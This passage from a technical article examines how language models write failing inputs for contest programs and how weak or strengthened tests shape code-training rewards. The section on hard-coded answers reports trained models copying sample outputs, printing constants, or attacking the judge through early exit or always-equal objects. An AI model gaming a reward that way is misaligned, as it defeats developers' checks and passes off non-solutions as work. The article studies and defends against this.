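If the tests reject all 30 wrong programs in a sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the survival rate p, the share of wrong programs that pass, satisfies (1 − p)^30 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 9.5%. The tests could therefore still let through nearly one wrong program in ten, since rejecting all 30 would be unlikely but possible at that rate.

| Wrong programs run | Survivors | Survival rate could be as high as |
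|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 39% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The row for six programs matters because 30 programs split evenly across five families leave only six per family. An auditor who wants a limit of about 10% for every family needs 30 programs per family, or 150 in total. The programs must also be independent. Thirty copies of the same hashing template run on one problem's tests are closer to one independent program than to 30, so it's better to use a different problem for each.

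## Producing targeted tests with language models

An audit can show that a dataset's tests accept wrong programs, but catching those programs requires new inputs, which nobody has written for most problems. Codehacks covers only Codeforces and lacks most of the long inputs, and no contestant has attacked the problems that a dataset's makers wrote themselves. Several groups have therefore tried having language models write the missing inputs.

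A model can read the problem statement, guess which wrong methods people will try, and write inputs meant to break them, as GPT-4o did for the hacking inputs in HARDTESTS. Or it can read one wrong program, as a hacker does, and look for an input on which that program fails. The first approach needs to be done only once per problem, and its tests can be used on every program. The second gives the model more information, but the model has to start again for each program, and the input it finds may not break any others.

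### What reading the program adds

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* compares the two tasks in a benchmark named TestCase-Eval, which has 500 Codeforces problems and 100,000 wrong submissions. In the guessing task, a model is given only the problem statement and writes up to 20 inputs. Its score is the share of wrong programs that at least one input breaks. In the reading task, the model is given one wrong program and can write only one input to break it. Two contestants, rated 2080 and 2237, did both tasks for 20 of the problems.

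| | One input, statement only | 20 inputs, statement only | One input, after reading the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.8% | 90.9% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.9% | 82.6% | 41.6% |

Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had the best score among the models on both tasks, 95.7% with a set of 20 inputs and 43.8% with a single targeted input. The main reason for the gap is that 20 inputs can cover 20 different mistakes, and a program counts as caught if it fails on any of them. A single input aimed at the wrong mistake usually scores nothing. Many of the programs are also easy to break, since one input written without seeing them catches about half.

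The remaining programs are much harder to break. If each of the 20 inputs had an independent 50.8% chance of breaking each program, the set would miss fewer than one program in a million. It missed 4.3%, so some programs survive nearly every input the model generates. Reading the code should help most with those programs.

Reading the wrong program helped the experts a great deal. With one input each time, their score rose from 56.2% to 93.3%. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 50.8% to 43.8%. Its two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the reading task used only a sample of the wrong programs, but they show no clear benefit from reading. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gained about ten points. Qwen3-32B was also much worse at breaking slow programs (21.2%) than programs that print a wrong answer (52.2%).

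### Programs that had passed the official tests

Sinha and colleagues collected 324 wrong programs into a harder benchmark, REFUTE. For each problem, they preferred a program that had passed all the problem setters' tests before somebody hacked it. If there was none, they favoured programs that had passed many tests before failing. They left out programs with planted errors and programs that failed quickly on randomly generated tests.

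The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke 8.9% of the programs. Judging by its contest rating, it should have solved about 49% of the problems itself. Showing it a correct solution raised the share of programs it broke only to 9.3%. Letting models run code before answering had no consistent effect. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 5.8% to 8.6%, while o3-mini dropped from 8.6% to 6.8%. On the programs that people had hacked after the contest, these two models averaged about 4% across all methods.

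Sinha and colleagues also told the models to search for a breaking input by writing a random test generator and a brute-force solution, then comparing that solution's output with the suspect program's for up to two minutes. With this method o3-mini scored 8.3%, no better than before, but it broke some programs, equal to 6% of the benchmark, that its other attempts had missed. On average, 35% of the searches ended with an input that didn't work, usually because the brute-force solution was wrong. When the search used a known correct solution instead, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 4.0% to 15.1%. Makers of reward datasets usually have a correct solution to use in this way, unlike hackers on Codeforces.

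Those models date from around the start of 2025, and newer ones are far better at this. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on UOJ-Bench, a benchmark that draws on submissions to the Universal Online Judge. Its hard part has 1,046 wrong programs that passed the standard tests but were later hacked by users. A model reads the problem statement and the program, decides whether the program is correct, and if it decides the program is wrong, writes a generator to print an input that makes it fail. The models in this table had one attempt and could not run code.

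| Model | Called the program wrong | Broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 87.6% | 10.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.5% | 38.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.7% | 67.1% |
| Best of the nine models | 89.9% | 77.0% |

The 77.0% can't be compared directly with REFUTE's 4%, because the programs come from different sites and REFUTE excluded the ones that random inputs break easily. But GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025, broke only 20.1% of the programs used for the 77.0% result, so most of the difference within the table must come from better models. Language models can now find counterexamples to subtle errors, though the best one still failed on nearly a quarter of the programs, all of which people had hacked.

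A model's verdict on a program is a poor substitute for an input that makes it fail. In the middle column, Qwen3.6 called 87.6% of the programs wrong, but that figure doesn't measure how well it judges correct programs. On the hard part of another set, where exactly two thirds of the programs are wrong, its verdicts were right 64.6% of the time, less than the 66.7% it would have scored by calling every program wrong.

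Running code helps these newer models much more than it helped the ones in REFUTE. With a sandbox to write and run their own tests, Qwen3.6 rose from 10.9% to 31.5% on the hard UOJ programs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 22.0% to 49.4%. The strongest models had no sandbox in this comparison, so they could probably score above 77.0% with one.

### How CodeHacker attacks a program

CodeHacker, which Shi and colleagues used to strengthen CodeContests+, gives a model the same kind of tools that hackers on Codeforces use. It first tests the validator and the checker.

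To calibrate the validator, the model writes one illegal input that the validator might accept and one unusual but legal input that it might reject. If either gets the wrong verdict, the model rewrites the validator and attacks the new version, until a set number of attacks in a row fail. The model calibrates the checker the same way, using a wrong output that looks right and a right output that differs from the stored answer.

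One problem asks for a string of digits split into groups of two or three with hyphens between them. The original checker ignored a trailing hyphen, so it would have accepted "12-34-" for 1234, which the new checker rejects. A model can also misjudge which outputs are right and break a good checker by "correcting" it. CodeHacker therefore uses tiny inputs at this stage, makes the model derive the answer step by step, and has a second model check the derivation. Experts had to repair validators or checkers by hand in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems.

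The attack begins with what Shi and colleagues call a code analyst, which is the model with two tools. It can run the target program on small inputs to test a suspected bug, and it can run Python to check its arithmetic. For example, if a program adds up the squares from 1 to a million in a 32-bit integer, the analyst can compute the total in Python, about 3.3 × 10^17, and confirm that the program overflows. The analyst then writes a report on the likely bug.

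Three generators turn suspicions into inputs:

- **The stress generator** prints large random inputs and a few small edge cases. The model writes it from the statement alone, so its inputs are really random tests.
- **The model-written generator** uses the program's code and the analyst's report. The model writes a C++ program that prints the input, because it could not type out 200,000 numbers reliably itself.
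- **The anti-hash generator** takes the hash constants from the code and calculates two colliding strings, which the model then builds into a valid input.

If the input is invalid or the target survives it, the model gets the result back and tries again, up to five times.

One of CodeHacker's successful hacks was for a task that asks for N as a sum of four different positive numbers, at least three of which are products of two different primes. The target program always printed 6, 10, 14 and N − 30. This works unless N − 30 repeats one of the other three numbers, so CodeHacker chose N = 36, 40 and 44. A random test with N drawn from 1 to 200,000 would use one of these values about once in 67,000 cases. Running every N up to 50 would find all three without anyone reading the program.

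Another target used a rule based on the remainder of n divided by 4 to choose which numbers to leave out of a set. The rule had no mathematical basis, but it worked for many values of n. The stress generator produced a failing case at n = 998,787. A reader could tell that the rule was suspect without knowing which n would break it.

With DeepSeek V3.2 as the model, CodeHacker broke 64.8% of its targets. With the same model's reasoning switched off, it broke 23.8%. GPT-5-Mini reached 51.4%, and Shi and colleagues used it to measure what each part contributes:

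| Version of CodeHacker | Programs broken |
|---|---|
| Complete | 51.4% |
| Without the anti-hash generator | 51.0% |
| Without the stress generator | 50.1% |
| Without the code analyst | 49.9% |
| Without retries | 46.6% |

Retries matter most, and a first attempt often fails just because the input is invalid. The effects of the analyst and the stress generator are small and could be partly due to chance. CodeHacker used the anti-hash generator on only about 0.4% of submissions but broke all of them. Removing it lowered the share of submissions broken by 0.4 points, so the other generators must have broken hardly any of those programs. This is expected, since a model can't find a collision for a good modulus by thinking about edge cases.

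The model has access to the program's code in every version. Even without the analyst, it reads the code when it writes its generator. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the 51.4% depends on reading the code.

These rates can't be compared with REFUTE's either. CodeHacker's targets had passed the tests in CodeContests+ but failed the official ones, so the official tests already included an input that breaks each of them. REFUTE preferred incorrect programs that the official tests had missed. It also left out slow programs and those that a random generator could break, while CodeHacker counts timeouts and includes a random generator. CodeHacker is told whether each attempt worked and can try again, but the agents in REFUTE could resubmit only if their input was invalid. CodeHacker also used newer models.

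*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a system that attacks its own solutions before submitting them, uses the same three kinds of attack. Its Hacker agent picks one, tries another if that fails, and by default stops after three rounds. It also keeps a catalogue of past exploits, which records the kind of bug, the input pattern and the attack that worked. The agent learns from the results which entries to consult, without any change to the underlying model. With GPT-5.4, the whole system raised the share of CodeContests problems solved from 40.0% to 82.4%, but three other agents plan, write and test the solutions, so most of that gain may not come from hacking.

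### Guessing the mistakes in advance

A judge that needs tests before any wrong programs exist has to guess which inputs will expose mistakes. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) divides test generation among three generators. The first enumerates as many small inputs as it can. The second makes large random and extreme inputs, including some that target common greedy rules or cause hash collisions. The third builds inputs whose structure makes slow methods take as long as possible.

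To choose a validator, AutoCode has a model write 10 valid inputs and 30 that break a rule only slightly, then three validators. It keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly. For interactive problems, like the one about the hidden train, the judge also needs a program to answer the contestant's queries. AutoCode tests versions of this program on wrong solutions, which it creates by making small changes to the reference solution, such as replacing < with ≤. It keeps the version that accepts the original and rejects the largest number of altered copies.

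On 720 recent Codeforces problems, AutoCode's verdicts matched the official ones for 98.7% of programs. Language models wrote the programs, and about three quarters of them, around 17,800, were wrong. AutoCode let through 1.3% of the wrong programs, or about 230. It would have let through about 300 without the small exhaustive inputs, and about 250 without the inputs meant to expose slow programs. These differences are close to the margin of error, and the generators seem to catch many of the same wrong programs.

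An earlier version of the experiment gave a less favorable result. It used 7,538 older problems, programs written by people, and a different model to write the tests. AutoCode accepted only 3.7% of wrong programs but rejected 14.1% of correct ones. If the tests had been used as a training reward, those correct programs would have received no reward.

The coding agents in the study by Xie and colleagues also work without seeing the programs they target. Together, the five agents exposed 906 wrong programs that AtCoder had accepted. All five had the same instructions, but none found more than 597 of these programs. An agent running on GPT-5.4 found 589, and the other four found the remaining 317. Combining agents may therefore produce a more thorough test set than picking the best one.

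Xie and colleagues also checked how much the agent's way of working adds to the model. They took DeepSeek V4 Pro and had it write tests either as an agent, with tools and several steps, or in a single reply. For 62 wrong programs on 19 problems, sets of 50 inputs caught these shares:

| Method, all with the same model | Programs caught |
|---|---|
| CodeContests+ procedure | 41.4% |
| One reply | 66.5% |
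| Four replies, mixed into one set of 50 | 79.0% |
| Agent | 90.3% |

A model that writes everything in one reply gets no feedback on whether its inputs are valid. Mixing four replies closed about half of the gap with the agent, so part of the agent's advantage may come from variety alone. With so few problems, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Feedback from running code may matter less than it seems. In the study's comparison on older human submissions, each additional input from the agent caught another 2.6% of the wrong programs, and withholding the feedback lowered this only to 2.5%.

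Cost is the other argument for guessing. Xie and colleagues report an estimate from UOJ-Bench that attacking every full-score submission individually would cost $100,000 a year. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of programs for the same few problems, and most of them will share a small number of mistakes. It would make more sense to read and attack a sample of the programs that pass, then add the successful inputs to the tests used for every program.

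### Training a model to find failing inputs

The models described so far learned to attack programs only as a by-product of general training. A developer can also reward a model directly for breaking programs, provided the model succeeds often enough to learn.

The simplest method doesn't require knowing which of two programs is correct. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a model two candidate programs and asked for a valid input on which they print different answers. The reward was 1 for such an input, 0 for a valid input on which they agree, and −1 for an invalid one. The model first learned from about 60,000 successful attempts by a larger model, then practised on 10,000 pairs of programs whose outputs differed on few inputs.

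If the problem has a single right answer, a disagreement between two programs means that at least one is wrong, but doesn't show which. Ma and colleagues used the inputs to choose among many candidates by voting. A program gets a vote for each input on which it gives the most common output, and the program with the most votes is selected. This fails if most of the candidates share a mistake.

They tested it on OJBench, a set of 232 hard contest problems, with 64 candidate solutions per problem from Qwen3-235B. A candidate chosen at random was correct for 37.1% of problems. Voting raised this to 44.2% with 512 random inputs and to 48.6% with 512 inputs from the trained model. In a smaller test with 64 inputs, the trained model, which has 30 billion parameters, reached 47.3%, while untrained models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters both reached about 43%.

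The trained model also found an input on which two programs that a benchmark had labelled correct gave different answers. The task is to repeatedly remove two neighbouring numbers from a list and make the sum of their differences as large as possible. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one program printed 159, which is correct, and the other printed 167. Removing 98 and 77 adds 21, removing 86 and 25 adds 61, and removing 2 and 79, which are then neighbours, adds 77. The program that printed 167 had a bug in how it recorded which numbers were neighbours.

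When a model has to break one particular program and also state the correct output, success can be too rare to learn from. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a training method that samples 16 attempts and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that group. This happens in 98% of groups when the success rate is one in a thousand, but in only 19% when it is 10%.

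Training in two stages solved this. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for any test where its predicted output matches the reference solution's, unless the test copies an example from the problem statement. Once about 75% of its tests meet this condition, a test must also make a wrong program fail to earn the reward. The wrong programs are recent ones by the same model, so they reflect its current mistakes. A small model trained under the second rule from the start earned almost no reward for a long time.

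The two stages correspond to two quantities. Let α be the share of tests with a wrong expected output, and δ the share that correctly break a given wrong program. Suppose the model chooses among N candidates by counting how many of K independent tests each one passes. If at least one candidate is correct and δ is greater than α, Xu and colleagues prove that the chance of choosing a wrong one is at most

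(N − 1) · e^(−K(δ − α)²/2)

The first stage lowers α and the second raises δ. But the bound is loose. With 32 candidates and 32 tests, as in one of the paper's experiments, it gives no guarantee unless δ − α is above 0.46.

The measured benefit depends on the benchmark. On TACO, a model with 7 billion parameters gained 4.3 points before training and 11.3 afterwards by using its own tests to choose among 16 candidates. On LiveCodeBench, with 32 candidates, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 11.8. The candidates had also improved, so neither change measures the tests alone. A more basic problem is that neither reward checks whether the input obeys the constraints. A model could earn rewards for an illegal input that the reference solution happens to handle and the wrong program doesn't. Adding a validator to reject illegal inputs would prevent this.

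Deng and colleagues deal with rare success by giving partial credit instead. Their model also has to say whether the program is correct, and 85% of its training programs were wrong. When they rewarded only the verdict, it mostly stopped running code, from 4.9 tool calls per attempt to less than one, and its accuracy on new programs stayed below 60%. They then moved most of the reward to the input:

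| What the model achieves on a wrong program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Calls it wrong | 0.05 |
| Writes a generator that runs | 0.05 |
| Produces a valid input | 0.10 |
| Breaks the program | 0.75 |
| Also names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

A model that accepts a correct program receives the full reward of 1, because no input can prove a program correct. Under these rules, a model that accepts every program would average 0.15. One that calls every program wrong and always supplies a valid input that doesn't make the program fail would average 0.17. Breaking half of the wrong programs raises the average to about 0.5, well above what either guessing strategy earns.

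After this training, Qwen3.6 with its sandbox broke 50.7% of the hard UOJ programs, up from 31.5%. The best general model broke 77.0% in one attempt without running any code, but a model with 35 billion parameters is much cheaper to run on thousands of programs. Deng and colleagues also add a bonus of 0.10 to the reward for a valid input that breaks a program the official tests had accepted, and their model found at least two such inputs.

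## Using targeted tests as a training reward

Many developers train code-writing models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several programs for one problem, and the judge gives each a reward. The algorithm calculates each program's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the program's reward and, usually, dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A false positive raises the group's average reward, so it changes the update for every program in the group.

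### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two are correct, two use a wrong greedy rule but still pass the tests, and four fail. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The developer then adds a targeted test that both greedy programs fail.

| Programs | Reward before | Advantage before | Reward after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
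| Two correct | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Two with the greedy rule | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Four that already failed | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

Before the change, training reinforces the greedy rule as strongly as the correct method. Afterwards it reinforces only the correct one.

The effect is larger on a problem the model can't yet solve. If none of the eight programs is correct but the two greedy ones pass, those two get +1.73 each and the model learns only the wrong rule. With the targeted test, all eight get 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, which is better than learning the wrong rule. On an easy problem, six correct programs and two greedy ones might all pass, so there is no update. Adding the targeted test creates an update, with +0.58 for each correct program and −1.73 for each greedy one.

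*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a formula for the average effect. Test errors multiply the training signal by

1 − (share of wrong programs that pass) − (share of correct programs that fail)

In the first example, two of the six wrong programs pass, so the signal is two thirds of what perfect tests would give. The formula assumes that grading errors depend only on whether a program is correct. But tests that fail to catch an incorrect greedy rule fail every time, so training keeps rewarding the same mistake.

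Random errors are less harmful than persistent false positives, which don't average out. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studied random errors by flipping test results, with new flips each time the model attempted a problem. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), training tolerates up to 15% of such noise with little loss because it averages out.

### All or nothing, or the fraction passed

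Some developers reward the fraction of tests passed instead. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, trained models on synthetic contest problems with a reward of 5 times that fraction, or −2 if the program didn't compile. They chose this reward because it gives more feedback than an all-or-nothing one and makes training converge faster. If every program in a group fails at least one test, an all-or-nothing reward gives them all the same score, even if some are nearly correct.

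Rewarding the fraction of tests passed has the disadvantage that one decisive hack among 100 tests changes the score by only 1%. RobustTests, the dataset by Zhang and colleagues, comes with a compromise reward that gives a program 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction passed.

| Reward | Passes 99 of 100 tests | Passes all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 1 |
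| Fraction passed | 0.99 | 1 |
| X-Coder | 4.95 | 5 |
| RobustTests | 0.099 | 1.1 |

How much the 1% matters depends on the rest of the group. If the hack is one of 100 tests in the eight-attempt example, and the four programs that already failed pass 40 tests each, the fraction reward gives the correct programs an advantage of +1.02 and the greedy ones +0.98, so the hack has almost no effect. If all six wrong programs pass 99 tests, however, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the correct programs +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, the same as under the all-or-nothing reward.

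A developer can also score the difficult tests separately. *Code-A1* (2026) averages the pass rate on newly generated tests with the pass rate on stored tests that the model failed earlier. If there are ten stored tests, failing one lowers the reward by 5% of the maximum, however many new tests there are.

### What the training runs show

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 5,000 problems that appear in both TACO and HARDTESTS. One run used TACO's tests and the other used those from HARDTESTS, both with an all-or-nothing reward. They then evaluated the models on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems.

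| Training tests | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| HARDTESTS | 39.4% | 64.8% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves about one more problem than the untrained model. A related experiment suggests that this gain means little. He et al. fine-tuned the same model on its own solutions, and it scored 34.0% after training on solutions that had failed the tests, but 32.8% after training on a random mix of passing and failing ones. The mix should have been at least as good, so a difference of about one percentage point is probably noise.

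The ten-attempt result is stronger, with 68 problems solved compared with 60 after training on TACO. If k problems change result between two models, the net difference has a standard error of about √k from chance alone. If a fifth of the 105 problems changed, the standard error would be about 4.6 problems, so a gain of eight is suggestive but not conclusive. This estimate leaves out variation between training runs, and the paper reports only one score per test set.

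Neither run isolates the effect of the hacking inputs, because HARDTESTS also has different random tests and better checkers. On a division problem that allows a small error, TACO's tests rejected a correct program because it printed more decimal places than the stored answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from rewarding correct programs that TACO's tests rejected. Measuring what the hacking inputs contribute would take a third run with only those inputs removed from HARDTESTS.

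The comparison in the CodeHacker paper comes closer. Shi and colleagues trained the same small model with tests from CodeContests+, and again with the version strengthened by generated hacks. Each problem got eight attempts and an all-or-nothing reward. They evaluated the models on 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench, while all the training problems came from Codeforces. The appendix gives percentages by difficulty, which match these counts:

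| Problems solved | Before training | CodeContests+ | With generated hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (67), one attempt | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| Medium (68), one attempt | 43 | 40 | 45 |
| Hard (152), one attempt | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| All 287, one attempt | 122 | 126 | 134 |
| All 287, five attempts | 153 | 157 | 163 |

The model trained with the strengthened tests solved eight more problems in one attempt (46.7% compared with 43.9%) and six more in five attempts. If the two models had different results on a fifth of the problems, the standard error would be about 7.6 problems, so a gain of eight could easily be due to chance. The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs. Even a reliable gain couldn't be credited to targeting alone, because Shi and colleagues had also corrected validators and checkers, and the hacks made the test sets larger. No run added the same number of random tests for comparison.

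*EvolveCoder* tracks a model's performance as its tests grow harder. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, collected 64 programs per problem from eight models. In each of three rounds, a language model saw five of these programs with their test results and wrote new tests. Some were aimed at errors the existing tests had missed, and others had to separate programs with nearly the same results. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the dataset from each round:

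| Training data | Problems | Tests per problem | LiveCodeBench | Average of five scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.2% | 44.8 |
| Before the first round | 18,803 | 10.8 | 56.0% | 46.6 |
| Round 1 | 20,867 | 20.9 | 57.2% | 47.2 |
| Round 2 | 21,412 | 28.4 | 59.6% | 48.5 |
| Round 3 | 21,642 | 35.0 | 59.7% | 49.0 |

The average rises at every step. If the four trained models differed only by chance, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of them falling in this order, so the trend is better evidence than any single step. But the number of tests also more than tripled and the number of problems grew by 15%, so a model trained with 35 ordinary tests per problem might have improved as much.

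RobustTests gives the most informative breakdown. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems and apparently used the same number of tests for each method. They write tests against faulty programs, then keep tests that break different sets of those programs.

| Tests used for training | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.4% |
| HARDTESTS method | 65.3% |
| Written directly by a language model | 65.8% |
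| CodeContests-O | 66.2% |
| Selection only | 66.9% |
| Tests from faulty programs only | 66.8% |
| Both | 67.8% |
| Both, with partial credit | 68.4% |

Selecting more varied tests from the existing ones helped about as much as writing new tests against faulty programs. Adding those new tests to the selection gained another 0.9 points. The HARDTESTS method, which includes hacking inputs, did no better here than asking a model for tests directly. However, these are small gaps between single scores, so the order of neighbouring rows could easily change in another run.

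Only Zhang's experiment measures the noise properly. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 simple Python tasks, five times with the original tests (about three per task) and five times with about 105 generated tests per task. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the models trained with the generated tests scored only 0.2 points higher on new tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7.

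This suggests that fewer false positives don't necessarily produce a much better model. It doesn't show whether hacks would help, because the extra tests weren't targeted, the tasks were far easier than contest problems and the models were small. The stronger tests also had flaws. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that the weak tests had rewarded and the strong ones rejected, and confirmed real errors in about 48%.

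An experiment to isolate the effect of targeting would use the same problems and checkers in two versions, adding targeted tests to one and an equal number of random tests to the other. With one attempt per problem, and results that differ between the versions on a fifth of the problems, detecting a two-point difference would take about 2,000 evaluation problems. More attempts per problem would lower that number, but each version would still need several training runs.

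### Hard-coded answers and plausible algorithms

A model can earn a reward without solving the problem by copying the sample answers into its program. Wu and colleagues read 700 programs by one of their trained models, four for each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems. They found 56 that contained hard-coded sample answers and four that printed a constant or a similarly crude guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed all the hidden tests. The other contained a correct algorithm as well as the copied answers.

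Almost any new input will catch a program that only copies the sample outputs, so no hack is needed. An all-or-nothing reward then gives the program nothing, but a reward based on the fraction of tests passed still gives it partial credit. If two of 20 tests are the samples, X-Coder's formula gives 0.5 for copying their outputs and 0 for an honest attempt that compiles but passes no tests. Leaving the samples out of the reward removes this incentive.

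A plausible wrong algorithm is harder to catch because it is a real attempt at the problem and gives the right answer on most inputs. Examples are the greedy coin program and the program that walks up a tree from every vertex, which take a targeted test or a well-chosen generator to catch. The false positives in Zhang's experiment also looked like honest attempts. Their share held steady from the first training steps, and the untrained models made the same errors. Training seems to have kept rewarding existing mistakes without teaching the model to exploit the tests, at least over 400 steps.

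Some programs attack the judge, for example by ending the run early or returning an object that counts as equal to anything. Better test inputs don't stop these attacks, so the developer has to secure the judge.

### Wrong labels and unstable verdicts

A targeted test with a wrong expected output can do more harm than no test. In the example with eight attempts, if the reference solution has the same mistake as the greedy rule, the two greedy programs pass the new test and get +1.73, while the two correct programs fail and get −0.58.

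A wrong label does less damage if it makes every program fail. With the all-or-nothing reward, every program scores zero, so the group produces no update and the problem is wasted. With the fraction reward, every score falls by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. Wu and colleagues make this argument for their reward but acknowledge that it doesn't hold when a wrong label affects only some programs.

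They labeled each test input with the most common output from eight model-written solutions. On 500 TACO problems with known answers, 5.3% of the labels were wrong. If these errors were independent, only about a third of problems with 20 tests would have no wrong label. But when people checked 150 of the synthetic problems, they judged the labels correct for 87.3% of them, which suggests that errors cluster in a few problems. Nearly all the problems with wrong labels had empty expected outputs, which a simple filter now removes.

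Voting is less reliable when the solutions come from one model, since they tend to share mistakes. In another experiment, four solutions from one model gave 89.9% correct labels, while two from each of two models gave 92.6%. As with accepted programs on Codeforces, the risk is greatest for targeted tests, because the solutions may share the mistake the test is meant to catch.

Ruan and colleagues discard any test that fewer than 10% of their 64 programs pass, since its label is probably wrong. On a hard problem, this can remove the best test. If only five programs are correct and a test makes the other 59 fail, the filter discards it. A better check is to run programs already known to be correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) accepts new tests only if they reject very few such programs. This check rejected one set of generated tests that caught a wrong program but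 was so slow to run that most correct solutions failed too.

Timeouts make verdicts unstable even when the labels are right. If a correct program has a 1% chance of timing out on each of 20 large tests, it loses its all-or-nothing reward 18% of the time. Rerunning timeouts and setting a generous time limit both help. A well-built test allows a generous limit. On the list of falling heights, for example, a limit several times longer than usual would still separate the slow program from a correct one.

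### When a hash program deserves to fail

Whether to penalize a program that hashes with fixed constants depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. The penalty is fair for contests with hacking, but fixed constants pose almost no risk in a script that only processes trusted data.

If the developer penalizes fixed bases, a stored collision for one base isn't enough, because the model could learn to switch to another fixed base. The judge could instead read the constants from each program and calculate a collision for them, as CodeHacker does. Every program with a fixed base would then fail, so training would favor programs that choose the base at random.

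The penalty for a fixed base can also outweigh the rest of the problem. Suppose all eight programs use the right algorithm, but only one has a random base. That program gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the update depends entirely on the choice of base. It may be better to teach random bases on a few problems chosen for the purpose and leave calculated collisions out of the tests for other problems. Thue–Morse strings and large files of distinct strings can stay in the ordinary tests.

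### Whose mistakes to target

Hacks from Codeforces target mistakes that people made, and a model may make different ones. In the HARDTESTS experiments, 30% of the wrong programs by language models timed out. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, and timeouts made up about 8% of its failures on LiveCodeBench before training and about 11% after. The studies used different problems and languages, but the proportions differ enough that a developer should check how the model being trained fails before deciding which tests to add.

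Zhang's results suggest a way to do this with little work. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts predicted quite well where false positives would earn rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could run the same check with a small set of trusted hacks and write new targeted tests first for the problems where the largest number of wrong programs pass the existing tests.

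*Code-A1* trains a second model to write tests against the one that writes programs. The test writer receives a higher reward when its valid tests are harder for the current programs than the stored failures are. This keeps the tests aimed at current mistakes, but it makes the validity check more important because a test with an illegal input or a wrong label can look very hard.

Human hacks are still useful because people and models share many mistakes, such as storing large totals in 32-bit integers and relying on unproved greedy rules. If all of the model's programs pass a hack, it adds running time but no training signal. It may become useful if training leads the model to a new method, so it makes sense to run it occasionally instead of deleting it.

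### Keeping some hacks for evaluation

If a developer uses the same hacks for the training reward and the evaluation, a better score may only mean that the model has learned to pass those hacks. The developer therefore needs two held-out sets.

One evaluation set contains all the hacks for some problems that the model never trains on. It measures whether the model now avoids the same kinds of mistakes on new problems. Ordinary benchmarks may miss this improvement because their tests can accept the same wrong programs that the hacks were meant to catch, so a model's score may not rise when it stops writing them. Shi et al. and He et al. evaluated their trained models on LiveCodeBench, so their results may understate this kind of improvement.

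The other set contains some of the hacks for the training problems, held out to check the reward. If 40 of 1,000 rewarded programs fail a valid held-out hack, at least 4% of the rewards went to wrong programs. A rise in that share during training would suggest that the model is learning to write wrong programs that pass the reward tests.

Near-copies of a hack have to stay on the same side of the split. When one contestant breaks 36 programs with three input files, putting 18 of those hacks in each set leaves both sets with nearly the same inputs. Developers can group hacks by the programs they break, as Zhang and colleagues do when selecting varied tests, and assign each group to one set.
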